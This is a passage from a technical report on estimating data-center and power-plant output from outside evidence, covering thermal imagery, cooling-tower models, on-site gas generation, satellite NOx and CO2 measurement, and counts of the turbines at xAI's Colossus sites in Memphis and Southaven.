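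Thermal images can also mislead by showing heat left over from work that has ended. *Checks and Balances*, published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, followed the laboratory at Yongbyon that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Thermal images showed much more heat there in spring 2016 than a year earlier, which matched other signs of activity. The signal was still high in August, when the work had probably ended. 38 North suggests that the building may have needed time to cool in hot weather, though some work may also have continued.

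A chiller has much less mass than a building and should cool faster after it stops. A harder problem is that the same load can produce different thermal patterns. At half load, the operator could run half the chillers at full capacity or all of them at half. Running all of them can save electricity, because a fan's power grows with roughly the cube of its speed. An observer counting warm chillers would then see a fully active site, even though it was at half load. A count is more informative while the owner is still filling the buildings with servers and whole rows of chillers remain off.

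### Estimating megawatts

The US Department of Energy has tried for decades to estimate power from waste heat, mainly to monitor suspected weapons programs. In *Cooling tower and plume modeling for satellite remote sensing applications*, Powers (1995) studied the visible plume of water droplets above a cooling tower. Unlike clear air, the droplets emit enough infrared for a sensor to measure. But their emissivity depends on the wavelength, the amount of water and the droplet size, so two plumes at the same temperature can look different.

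The department later tested its Multispectral Thermal Imager satellite on five nuclear power plants while teams on the ground measured the water, air and weather. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes using the images to check simulations of the warm water or air that left each plant. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports that at one of the five, Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the infrared temperature of the plume fell as a reactor shut down, which is good evidence that a plume can show a large change in power. Estimates of the plume's volume from video cameras were less reliable, typically 20 to 30% above the simulated volume and in one case twice as large.

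An observer can also measure the temperature inside the tower's opening. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, built software that uses this temperature to calculate how much heat the tower releases. The observer must also supply the weather and the flow of cooling water, and know whether the fans are on. At suspected weapons sites, towers often run for long periods with the fans off while warm water still circulates.

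The tower model was tested against measurements at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. If the observer knows the water flow, a 20% error in the water's temperature drop causes a 20% error in the heat estimate.

| Tower | Fan | Average measured drop | Average modeled drop | Average error of a single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area | On | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C (19% of the measured drop) |
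| F-Area | Off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C (65%) |
| H-Area | On | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C (22%) |
| H-Area | Off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C (53%) |

These errors come from the tower model alone. An observer using a thermal image must also correct the measured temperature for the tower's materials and for the vapor in front of them. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) found that these corrections can range from about 1 to 9 °C. In the 530 MW example above, reading the exhaust air as 30 °C instead of 35 °C would underestimate the heat by about 30%.

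Sobecki and colleagues made the best comparison of image-based estimates with known power, although they used ordinary cameras, not thermal ones. Eight ground-based cameras surrounded a 12-fan cooling tower at a gas-fired power plant, which released 400 to 700 MW of heat. Software reconstructed the visible plume's volume from the images, and a model calculated how much heat would produce a plume of that size in that weather. Across 289 plumes, the average error was 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data.

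That figure describes the average over many plumes, and single estimates were far worse. A follow-up, *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), reports an overall average error of about 5%, but errors in individual cases ranged from nearly zero to 118%. An observer who knew the tower's normal range and always guessed 550 MW would never have been off by more than 38%.

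Weather causes much of the difficulty in estimating heat from plumes. The largest plume had almost 250 times the volume of the smallest, while the heat varied by less than a factor of two. An error of 1 °C in the *dew point*, a measure of humidity, adds 17% to the average error. To reduce this error, the researchers averaged data from 11 weather stations.

It took more than 50 plumes to bring the average error below 5%. Bernstein found five usable images a year, and at that rate a satellite would need ten years to collect 50 plumes.

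A neural network predicted the individual results much better, with an R² above 0.95 compared with 0.36 for the physical model. But the researchers trained it on the plant's own operating data and known power, then tested it on other cases from the same tower. An observer of a foreign data center would have no such training data. A cooperative agreement might provide some, for example by letting inspectors record images and meter readings together for a few months.

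None of these studies tested air-cooled chillers, which many AI data centers use and which produce no visible plume. For these chillers, an observer would need to know the temperature of the exhaust air and how much air the fans move. A thermal image might give a rough exhaust temperature by showing how warm the fan blades and grilles are, but it doesn't show the fans' speed.

### Land temperature around data centers

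Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, looked for waste heat on a much larger scale. They combined MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a 500 m grid, with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. To limit the influence of cities, they kept the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas, and after removing problematic data they had about 6,700 data points. For each site, they calculated

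> temperature rise = average for the month the site opened − average for the preceding k months,

after removing the effect of the seasons. With a five-year baseline, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The study reports a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from the sites and estimates that the effect could reach more than 340 million people.

The average rise hardly changed with the length of the baseline, from 2.03 °C for one year to 2.12 °C for ten, so slow climate warming is unlikely to explain most of it. The study attributes the rise to waste heat, but it doesn't compare data centers with other new buildings. A new warehouse would also replace soil and plants with roofs and pavement, which heat up more in the sun. The study also doesn't test whether sites that draw more power warmed more.

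In a blog post, Masley says the new surfaces almost certainly explain the entire rise. Uptime Institute also thinks roofs and parking lots are the more likely cause. It points out that the study's data centers, at 10 to 20 MW, produce relatively little heat, release it upward in a plume and power up gradually.

A rough calculation supports the doubts about waste heat. In still air, a surface 1 °C warmer than its surroundings loses about 15 watts more per square meter to the air and by radiation. Keeping all the land within 4.5 km of a site 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 950 MW, even if all the heat went into the ground. That is roughly 50 to 100 times the heat a 10 to 20 MW site releases.

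But one building's roof and parking lot can't directly warm land 4.5 km away either, and builders normally finish the roof months before a site opens. If the rise really is a sudden step in the opening month, neither explanation fits well. Other nearby development may contribute, or the step may partly come from how the researchers processed the data.

The study therefore can't separate waste heat from the effects of construction, so an observer can't use its 2 °C figure to estimate power. A better test would compare data centers with warehouses of similar size that opened at the same time. Another would track finished buildings as their owners filled them with servers, when the heat would increase but the roofs and pavement would stay the same.

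### How Yongbyon's reactor building lost its heat signal

In July 2022 and July 2023, CSIS could see the 5 MWe reactor as a warm spot in Landsat images. In December of both years, the river was also warm at and downstream of the point where the reactors discharge cooling water.

38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) shows rust and dirt on the building's roof and walls in February 2025 and a clean exterior in July. Workers resealed or replaced the roof and painted the walls between April and August while the reactor kept running, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025).

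Since then, the building has looked cold. Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, published an analysis of Landsat 9 data by Bruce Songhak Chung, a remote-sensing specialist in South Korea. On December 21, 2025, the building's surface was −5 to −6 °C, the air was −2 to −7 °C, and the river was 0 to −1 °C. On January 22, the building was −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river.

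Other signs showed that the reactor was running. A December 5 image in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) shows hot water leaving the reactor's cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building. Satellite images from late January show melted snow and ice along the riverbank, which Chung attributes to warm water from the two reactors.

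Chung thinks North Korea most likely covered the walls and roof with insulating cladding. He leaves open whether the purpose was to save energy or to hide the heat from satellites. In 2001, Bernstein had listed insulation and changes in emissivity among possible countermeasures. Either could contribute here, since new paint or metal may also have a different emissivity from the old rusty surface.

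The comparison with the river is less striking than it sounds, because flowing fresh water can't be much colder than 0 °C and almost any well-insulated roof would be colder than the river on such a day. CSIS had also found weak or missing signals in some winter images before the renovation. The stronger evidence is Chung's statement that the building has looked cold in every analysis since the renovation ended.

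Insulation can make a warm building look cool in a thermal image, but the heat inside still has to leave. If the reactor produces 25 MW of heat and its cooling water warms by 10 °C, it must discharge about 0.6 m³ of warm water every second. An observer who looked only at the roof would have thought the reactor was off, but the warm water in the river would have shown that it was running.

Insulating a data center's roof would hide very little of its heat, because most of the heat leaves through the cooling equipment. The owner could make the exhaust less conspicuous by mixing it with more outdoor air, but that would take more fans. Carrying away 100 MW of heat takes about 8,300 m³ of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C, and five times as much if it warms by only 2 °C. An observer should therefore check the fans, vents and water outlets of a cold-looking data center before concluding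 that it is idle.

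## How on-site generation hides load, and how to measure it

A data center that runs on its own generators can be nearly absent from the grid's records even when its chillers are working at full load. Such sites were rare until 2025. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Michael Thomas, lists 59 US data centers whose developers plan about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of the country's planned data-center capacity. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects through permits, company filings and satellite images.

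Developers announced 92% of that capacity after the start of 2025. In mid-2026 only about 2 GW was running, most of it at xAI's sites. Another 1% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had only been announced or was in early planning.

### Why developers build their own supply

Data centers generate power on site mainly because it lets them open sooner. Connecting a data center to the grid can take seven years in northern Virginia, and the utility AEP Ohio accepted no new data-center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to 12 million a year for each megawatt. A 500 MW site that opens two years early would bring in an extra $10 to 12 billion, so its owner can afford inefficient generators.

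Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028, and expect on-site generation to power over half of new US data centers from then on. The forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that sells its models by subscription. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027, so even the higher figure would have to triple during 2028 to reach 40 GW. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm orders, so equipment may not be the obstacle. But permits can hold up a project that already has its generators. In Vineland, New Jersey, for example, a developer is struggling to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant.

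### The equipment

Utilities usually build large *combined-cycle* plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. These turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity but take years to build. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe the smaller machines that data-center developers buy instead:

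| Equipment | Output of one unit | Time from cold start to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes |
| Medium-speed piston engines | 7–20 MW | About 10 minutes |
| High-speed piston engines | 3–5 MW | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cells | 0.325 MW | Not published |

Some turbines come on trailers, and GE Vernova, a turbine manufacturer, says it can install a 35 MW unit in 14 days. Fuel cells convert roughly 49 to 57% of the energy in natural gas to electricity without burning the gas. Pandey and colleagues say combined-cycle plants are 50 to 80% more efficient than a turbine alone, which implies that a turbine alone is 33 to 40% efficient.

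Many sites also have batteries, because the load from AI training changes faster than a turbine can adjust its output. Thomas finds that developers almost always build gas generation first, although many announcements include solar panels.

### What on-site generation does to each estimate

On-site generation affects grid records more than other evidence of a data center's power use. In Texas, a data center and its generators can form a *private use network* with a single connection to the grid, and ERCOT meters only the net exchange. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the state regulator approved a new version of this arrangement on June 18, in which ERCOT limits how much power the site may take from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW load that never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. Grid records would show at most a tenth of that site's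 consumption, and none of it in hours when the site exported power. Texas therefore already enforces a megawatt limit on individual data centers, but the limit applies to grid imports, not facility power.

Owners also have a financial reason to keep their net draw low. These sites pay for transmission according to their net draw in a few peak intervals, and ERCOT puts the saving from reducing it at more than $50,000 per megawatt per year, in slides published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers. An owner will want to run the generators hardest in those intervals, so the site's grid draw at peak times is an especially poor guide to its consumption.

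The residual method misses the same load. Sensors that detect power swings on the grid fail completely for a site with no grid connection. If a site has both a connection and its own generators, some of the swings still reach the grid.

Substations show how much power a site can import, so they also understate the supply of a site that generates its own. A nearby substation can also suggest a grid connection that doesn't exist. The energy company Williams is building a 350 MW gas plant for Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, with no connection to the grid, but the site is within a few hundred feet of a large utility substation. An observer who assumed that the substation served the data center would get both the power source and the capacity wrong. Thomas expects Meta to connect to the grid eventually, which would make that assumption partly correct.

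Cooling-based estimates still work when a site generates its own electricity, because 100 MW of server power becomes 100 MW of heat whatever the source. The exception, which Pandey and colleagues mention, is a site that uses waste heat from its generators to run *absorption chillers*, which need heat instead of electricity to produce cooling. A typical one needs about 1.4 MW of heat for each megawatt of heat it removes from the building, and the cooling towers must release both. For 100 MW of cooling, the towers would release about 243 MW, compared with about 120 MW for electric chillers, so an observer who assumed electric chillers would overestimate the servers' power by a factor of two.

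On-site generation makes thermal images harder to interpret but also more revealing. If a facility uses 100 MW from turbines that are 35% efficient, the turbines give off another 186 MW as waste heat. Anyone who took all the heat leaving the site for facility power would estimate 286 MW. But most of the extra heat leaves through a few very hot exhausts, which stand out much more clearly than chillers do.

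In principle, the cooling estimate is enough to calculate the hidden supply:

> on-site generation ≈ facility power estimated from cooling − grid import

However, the subtraction increases the relative error. Suppose facility power estimated from cooling is 300 MW, give or take a factor of 1.4, and the utility reports that the site imports 100 MW. Facility power is then between 214 and 420 MW, so on-site generation could be from 114 to 320 MW. To narrow this range, the observer has to look at the generators.

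### Counting generators

The simplest estimate is

> generating capacity = number of units × rated output of each unit.

Manufacturers sell generators in standard models, so an observer who recognizes the model knows its rating. But similar models are easy to confuse. The Stargate Frontier site in Texas is due to have 620 Jenbacher engines of a type that comes in 3.3 MW and 4.5 MW models. An observer who could count the engines but not tell the models apart could only place the total between 2,046 and 2,790 MW. Thomas lists the total as 2,580 MW.

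Air permits can settle the question, because in the United States an owner normally needs one to run gas turbines, and the application often names the model and output of every unit. But a permit describes what the owner may install, which can differ from what is there. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX builds so fast that it often identifies a site's power supply during construction, and that it moves mobile turbines between sites. Only a recent image can show such changes. In May 2026, for example, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 engines planned for a site in New Albany, Ohio.

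Even a perfect count usually overstates the load, because an off-grid site needs spare units. Pandey and colleagues work through two designs for a 200 MW load and describe a real plant, Socrates South, which Williams is building for Meta in New Albany:

| Generators for a load of about 200 MW | Installed capacity | Capacity of the units running |
|---|---|---|
| 26 piston engines of 11 MW | 286 MW | 253 MW (23 engines at about 80% load) |
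| 9 turbines of 30 MW | 270 MW | 210 MW (7 turbines at about 95% load) |
| Socrates South: 15 turbines of three types and 15 engines | 306 MW | Not given |

An observer who mistook installed capacity for load would overestimate the load by 35 to 53%. The margin can be smaller. For Stargate Frontier, Pandey and colleagues give an earlier figure of 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power capacity. They attribute most of that 64% difference to cooling and other overhead, which leaves a redundancy margin of only 10 to 17%. If an observer counted 300 MW of generators and knew nothing else about the site, a margin of 10 to 53% would put the load between about 196 and 273 MW.

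That range may shift down or up over time. The owner of a training site may decide to do without many of the spares because training can resume after an interruption, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that AI companies now tolerate more downtime than data-center customers used to. Hot weather could raise the range, because turbines produce less when the air is warm. In the American Southwest, a site might need ten or eleven turbines instead of the nine in the table.

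Installed capacity is still somewhat useful for a power cap as an upper limit. A site with no grid connection can use more power than its generators can produce only until its batteries run out.

### Finding which exhausts are hot

Thermal images can show which generators are running. The exhaust of a simple gas turbine is typically around 500 °C. A surface that hot emits about 40 times as much infrared as one at 30 °C, so a running turbine can stand out even when its stack is narrower than a pixel. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether a data center is operating and what power equipment it has. Cameras on the ground can also help. In DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), a retired Texas regulator who reviewed footage of xAI's Memphis site described a significant plume that rose far above the facility.

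Counting hot exhausts gives a better estimate of power draw than counting generators, but how much better depends on how the owner runs the generators. With the nine turbines in the table, the observer would see seven hot exhausts and estimate 210 MW, which is only 5% too high. With the 26 engines, the observer would see 23 hot exhausts and estimate 253 MW, about 25% too high. This estimate is worse because the owner runs more engines than necessary, each at part load, to reduce maintenance, and an engine at 80% load looks much like one at full load in a thermal image.

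### Measuring nitrogen dioxide

Gas turbines burn fuel at temperatures high enough to form nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the air. Satellites can measure one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, by the sunlight it absorbs. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used this to detect the turbines that supply Colossus 2.

Their instrument, NASA's TEMPO, images North America every hour of daylight, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km and a single image is too noisy to show such a plume clearly. The researchers therefore rotated each cloud-free image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks. The plume builds up along one line while the noise averages out. They also subtracted the pattern from the months before the turbines arrived, to remove the pollution from Memphis. Finally, they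 added up the nitrogen dioxide in slices across the plume and calculated

> NOx rate = nitrogen dioxide in a slice × wind speed × 1.38 × 1.78.

A slice is in kilograms per meter of plume, so multiplying it by the wind speed gives kilograms per second. The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitrogen oxides other than nitrogen dioxide. The factor of 1.78 corrects for underestimation. At seven US power plants with stack monitors, the uncorrected estimates were too low by that factor on average, and by factors of 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants.

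Individual two-week estimates still differed from the stack readings with a standard deviation of 213 kg per hour, so a plant would have to emit roughly 400 kg per hour for its estimate to be two standard deviations above zero. The first detection at Colossus 2 fits this threshold, at 530 kg per hour with an uncertainty of 220 kg per hour.

Converting the result to megawatts requires an emission factor. Gauld and colleagues infer 0.93 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour for turbines without special pollution controls, which would put the detection threshold at about 430 MW. But they calculated that factor by dividing the measured emissions by the turbines' full capacity. If the turbines ran at 70% on average, the true factor would be 1.33 kg and the threshold would be about 300 MW. An observer also can't use the factor to estimate those same turbines' output, because it already assumes they ran at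 full capacity.

Pollution controls are a bigger problem. *Selective catalytic reduction* uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. A permit for 41 turbines with this equipment allows about 47 kg of NOx per hour in total, an amount Gauld and colleagues say they could not detect. If an owner fitted the catalysts to every turbine, the plume would disappear from TEMPO's images while the electricity output stayed the same. Fuel cells also emit about 92% less NOx than turbines, according to Thomas.

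### Measuring carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide (CO2) is harder to remove from exhaust, and the amount emitted depends directly on how much fuel the plant burns. Natural gas releases about 0.18 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 35%-efficient turbine emits about 0.51 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. Detection limits can therefore be expressed in megawatts. The CO2 figures below come from *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025), which describes Tanager-1, a satellite launched in August 2024 with pixels 30 m wide.

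| Instrument | CO2 detection limit, tonnes per hour | Equivalent output of simple gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrometers on aircraft | About 8 | About 16 MW |
| Tanager-1, most sensitive mode | About 10 | About 20 MW |
| Tanager-1, standard mode | About 19 | About 37 MW |
| Tanager's goal for detecting 90% of sources | 100 | About 195 MW |
| Satellites with pixels several kilometers wide | About 1,600 | About 3,100 MW |

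The lower limits for Tanager-1 assume a moderately bright surface, the sun halfway up the sky, a light wind, and that a plume of one or two pixels is enough, which Duren and colleagues call insufficient for robust detection in practice. The realistic limit for a data center's power plant is probably somewhere between 20 and 195 MW. Tanager-1 is still far more sensitive than TEMPO, and catalysts don't affect its detection limit. It has already detected plants of the right kind. Carbon Mapper (2025), the nonprofit behind the project, published an image of CO2 plumes from two gas-fired power plants in Bahrain.

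Detecting a plume is easier than measuring it. The tests in which Tanager-1's estimates matched known releases and aircraft measurements all involved methane. For CO2, the best comparison with stack monitors comes from an earlier study, *Quantifying Global Power Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions With Imaging Spectroscopy*, which found agreement to within 21% on average at the time of measurement at 17 US coal and gas plants. In *Performance of airborne imaging spectrometers for carbon dioxide detection and emission quantification*, Kim, Cusworth and colleagues (2024) estimated annual emissions from occasional flights, with an uncertainty of 30% for whole regions. The uncertainty for a single plant would be larger, because errors at individual plants offset each other in a regional total.

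The observer must also know what kind of plant made the plume. A plume carrying 500 tonnes of CO2 per hour could come from about 970 MW of simple-cycle turbines or about 1,670 MW of combined-cycle generation. The observer can usually tell which from images, because a combined-cycle plant has large boilers behind its turbines and equipment to cool its steam.

Measuring NO2 and CO2 at once would help identify plants with pollution controls, which emit little NOx relative to their CO2. The German satellite EnMAP can do this with 30 m pixels, according to the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *German satellite measures CO2 and NO2 simultaneously from power plant emissions* (2025). It can also separate the plumes of plants only a few hundred meters apart, according to Wagner, Beirle and Borger's *High-resolution satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2* (2024). TEMPO can't, so Gauld and colleagues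 needed stack readings to rule out another gas plant 1.5 km from the turbines.

The first of three European satellites designed to measure CO2 from individual facilities almost daily won't launch before late 2027, according to *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (2026). *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes an existing global system that estimates a power plant's output from its visible plume of water vapor. This works only for plants with cooling towers or wet scrubbers, which are 4% of the world's plants. The simple turbines at data centers have neither. For plants without a usable satellite signal, the system multiplies capacity by a national average for that fuel, which could be badly wrong for a turbine that runs day and night for one customer.

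### Checking the fuel

A gas-fired plant also needs a steady supply of fuel. To generate 1 GW at an efficiency of 35%, it burns

> 1 GW ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 GW of gas.

Over a day, that is about 247 million megajoules. Natural gas contains about 38 megajoules per cubic meter, so the plant needs roughly 6.5 million cubic meters (230 million cubic feet) a day. At 60 times atmospheric pressure and 8 m per second, this flow would fill a pipe 0.4 to 0.5 m across. Builders have to dig a trench and clear a strip of land to lay the pipe, and satellite images can show both. Delivering the same energy as diesel would take more than 200 tanker trucks a day.

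The pipeline can limit the whole project. New Mexico blocked the one that would have supplied Project Jupiter, a data center for OpenAI and Oracle with 2.45 GW of planned fuel cells. By the same arithmetic, using Pandey and colleagues' figure for fuel-cell fuel use, that plant would need about 10.6 million cubic meters of gas a day. An observer who saw a pipeline with only half that capacity could conclude that the site could not run all its fuel cells at once.

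The flow of gas shows how much a plant actually generates, while pipe size gives only an upper limit on generation. Interstate pipelines in the United States post daily the volumes scheduled for each delivery point. If a data center's plant has its own delivery point, an outsider can use these volumes to estimate the plant's average output for the day without images. A plant on a pipeline that stays within one state may not appear in these data, and one delivery point can serve several customers.

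Efficiency is the main source of error here too. The 6.5 million cubic meters of gas that produce 1 GW in simple turbines would produce 1.7 GW in a 60%-efficient combined-cycle plant. A smaller error, of about 10%, comes from mixing two ways of counting the energy in gas. The 38 megajoules above include the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed, but manufacturers usually leave that heat out when they quote efficiency.

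### Backup generators and batteries

Generators may stay on site as backup after they stop supplying the data center. At Stargate Abilene, the developer is installing about 1 GW of gas generation so that training can start before the full grid connection is ready, and the turbines can then become backup. If a 1,000 MW data center has a 1,000 MW grid connection and 1,000 MW of backup turbines, adding the two overstates its load by a factor of two. The cooling equipment would show that the site can't use 2,000 MW. Permits can cause the same error when they list both primary and backup generators. For the planned Nexus site, the developer applied for 613 MW of gas engines to run the data center and 152 MW of diesel generators as backup, so only the 613 MW is relevant to normal supply.

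Batteries produce no energy, so their rated power doesn't belong in the count. Meta's Bowling Green site will have batteries rated at 339 MW, nearly as much as its 350 MW gas plant. The batteries will hold 678 MWh, enough to run the site for about two hours.

In those two hours, the owner could turn off every turbine while a satellite passed overhead, and the site would seem idle in a thermal image or a CO2 measurement. The largest installations could hide more, such as the 5.9 GWh that Knuhtsen and colleagues report at Colossus 2. Orbits are predictable, so an owner could time the shutdown in advance. The observer would have to use satellites that pass at different times, or check for running chillers in the same image.

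Daily gas deliveries are much harder to distort, because the turbines have to burn extra fuel to recharge the batteries. Two-week averages from TEMPO are slightly easier to distort, since the instrument works only in daylight. If the Bowling Green batteries charged every night and discharged evenly over 12 hours of daylight, they would lower the plant's daytime output by about 56 MW, or 16% of its capacity.

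### Distant power plants and supplies with little exhaust

The generators need not be next to the servers. In an August 2025 satellite image of Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis could count the chillers but saw no substation on the site. The power plant was across the state line. Cooling equipment without a visible power supply suggests that the power comes from off-site, and an analyst can then look for new power lines or trenches leading away from the buildings.

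A data center's load is harder to measure when the data center takes part of an existing plant's output. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list several such projects in Texas, including a 400 MW data center next to a gas plant and a planned 1,200 MW one for Amazon next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. The plant may burn as much fuel and release the same exhaust as before, but send less electricity to the grid. Measuring its fuel or exhaust therefore shows its total output but not who uses it. An observer would also need figures for the plant's exports, or would have to estimate the load from the data center's cooling.

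A nuclear reactor has no combustion exhaust, so plume measurements and gas records can't be used to estimate its output. But it must release about 2 GW of waste heat for every gigawatt of electricity, through cooling towers or into a river. Scher and Thiergart's concern about small naval reactors therefore applies mainly to clusters of tens or hundreds of megawatts, whose warm water would be easier to overlook.

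Solar power gives off no exhaust either, but it takes up a lot of land. Panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady 1 GW would take about 4 GW of panels. At 2 hectares per megawatt, they would cover 80 square kilometers, and the site would also need batteries for the night.

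## Memphis and Southaven, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders have observed the Colossus data centers from aircraft, satellites and the street since 2024. Court documents, a state inventory and SpaceX's stock-market filing have now revealed much of what those observers were trying to estimate, so the accuracy of their estimates can be checked.

xAI built three data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi. Colossus 1 is in southwest Memphis. Colossus 2 is about 8 miles away, on Tulane Road near the Mississippi border, and gets its electricity from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven. Colossus 3 is across the road from Colossus 2, on the Mississippi side, and uses the same plant. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. A subsidiary called MZX Tech owns the plant.

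### The turbines at Colossus 1

xAI started Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 with far less grid power than it needed, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On March 31, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposed the unpermitted turbines, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, puts their combined capacity at about 421 MW, drawing on court and company filings.

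The photographs couldn't show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were on and the others were stored at the site. SELC's thermal images from a few weeks later showed at least 33 giving off heat.

The chip count also implies that most of the turbines were running, if most of the GPUs were in use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 278 MW from February 2025, based on Elon Musk's statement that the site had 200,000 GPUs. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, facility power would be 334 to 389 MW, and the grid was supplying only 8 MW. Fifteen turbines of the model in the permit, at 16.5 MW each, could have produced 247 MW, less than the servers alone would need at full load.

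The temporary turbines then disappeared from Memphis around the time similar machines began to appear in Mississippi, according to an SELC attorney quoted in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. An observer who added an old count from Memphis to a new one from Southaven could therefore count the same turbines twice.

The county approved the 15 turbines in the application, but Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* found only 12 of that model, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW, in a satellite image from May 2026. In March 2025, by contrast, the company's paperwork had listed 20 fewer turbines than were on site.

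Epoch AI's later estimate for Colossus 1, 340 MW of IT power, was more successful. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which was renting the whole site, gave the site's capacity as more than 300 MW. This is a loose check, because "more than 300" would also fit 400, and Epoch AI had to assume that Anthropic meant IT power.

The estimate had also changed in the meantime. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw that some air-cooled chillers were gone and lowered its figure to 268 MW. The figure went back up to 340 MW in November, when the company expected a new substation to start supplying the site. But the federal power company TVA didn't approve the extra grid power until February 2026.

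Even the approval didn't show how much power the site drew. Because the new substation looked complete, Cleanview estimated that Colossus 1 was getting 300 MW from the grid. According to Voltgrid News, the Memphis Commercial Appeal reported in August that the city's utility, MLGW, was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. Almost all of that went to Colossus 1, so Cleanview's estimate was nearly twice the actual supply.

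The grid supply can also fall sharply for a few hours while the servers keep running. When TVA approved the first 150 MW in November 2024, its chief executive said xAI had promised to install batteries and show that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). Measured AI describes cuts of 50 to 80%, four or five times a year, for two to four hours each. The company can cover these cuts with batteries and turbines, so an outsider with a sensor on the grid might conclude that half the data center had shut down.

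### Counting turbines in Southaven

In June 2025 a reporter saw dozens of gas turbines and other energy equipment in a field in Southaven, two weeks after counting only six or seven turbines there. None of the equipment appeared to be running, according to The Daily Memphian's *XAI stockpiling massive equipment at vacant Mississippi lot*. Anyone counting turbines in satellite images that week would have mistaken stored equipment for a large power plant. xAI then bought a former Duke Energy plant on Stanton Road and began installing turbines there in August.

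The best reference for later counts is the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the state and MZX Tech signed in July. It lists the model, capacity and date added of each of the 69 temporary turbines, so we can work out how many were on site on any day. The outside counts from March and April come from photographs that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, used in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) in a lawsuit against xAI.

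| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Turbines | State's later list for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | 27 | 27 from January 6 |
| March 3 | NAACP, from photographs | 27 | 27 |
| April 14 | NAACP, from photographs | 33 | 37 |
| May | State regulator, reported by Scientific American | 46 | 45 on May 1, 58 from May 9 |
| May 13 | Cleanview, from a satellite image | 59 | 58 |
| May 15 | NAACP's expert, reported by Measured AI | 57 | 58 |
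| June | SpaceXAI in court, reported by Measured AI | 59 | 58 to June 8, 60 from June 10 |
| June | State regulator, reported by Scientific American | 60 | 60 from June 10 |
| July | State regulator, reported by Scientific American | 69 | 69 from July 15 |

The turbine counts differ mostly because they refer to different dates. Between April 23 and May 9, the company added 21 turbines totaling 585 MW. The regulator's count of 46 was right for about May 1 but a dozen too low nine days later. In its May 6 brief, the NAACP relied on the April 14 photographs and told the court there were 33 turbines. The state's list shows 54 on May 6.

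The counts from mid-May are very accurate by comparison. Cleanview's satellite count was one too high and the NAACP expert's was one too low, so each was off by less than 2%. Cleanview published its count of 59 even though the regulator had recently confirmed only 46. The expert had the help of an inventory from the company's own consultants, which she compared with aerial images.

The April 14 count is harder to explain because it is four turbines short of the list. Three turbines had arrived on April 3 and seven in late March. The company may have counted a turbine as added when its trailer arrived, while the analysts looked for finished installations.

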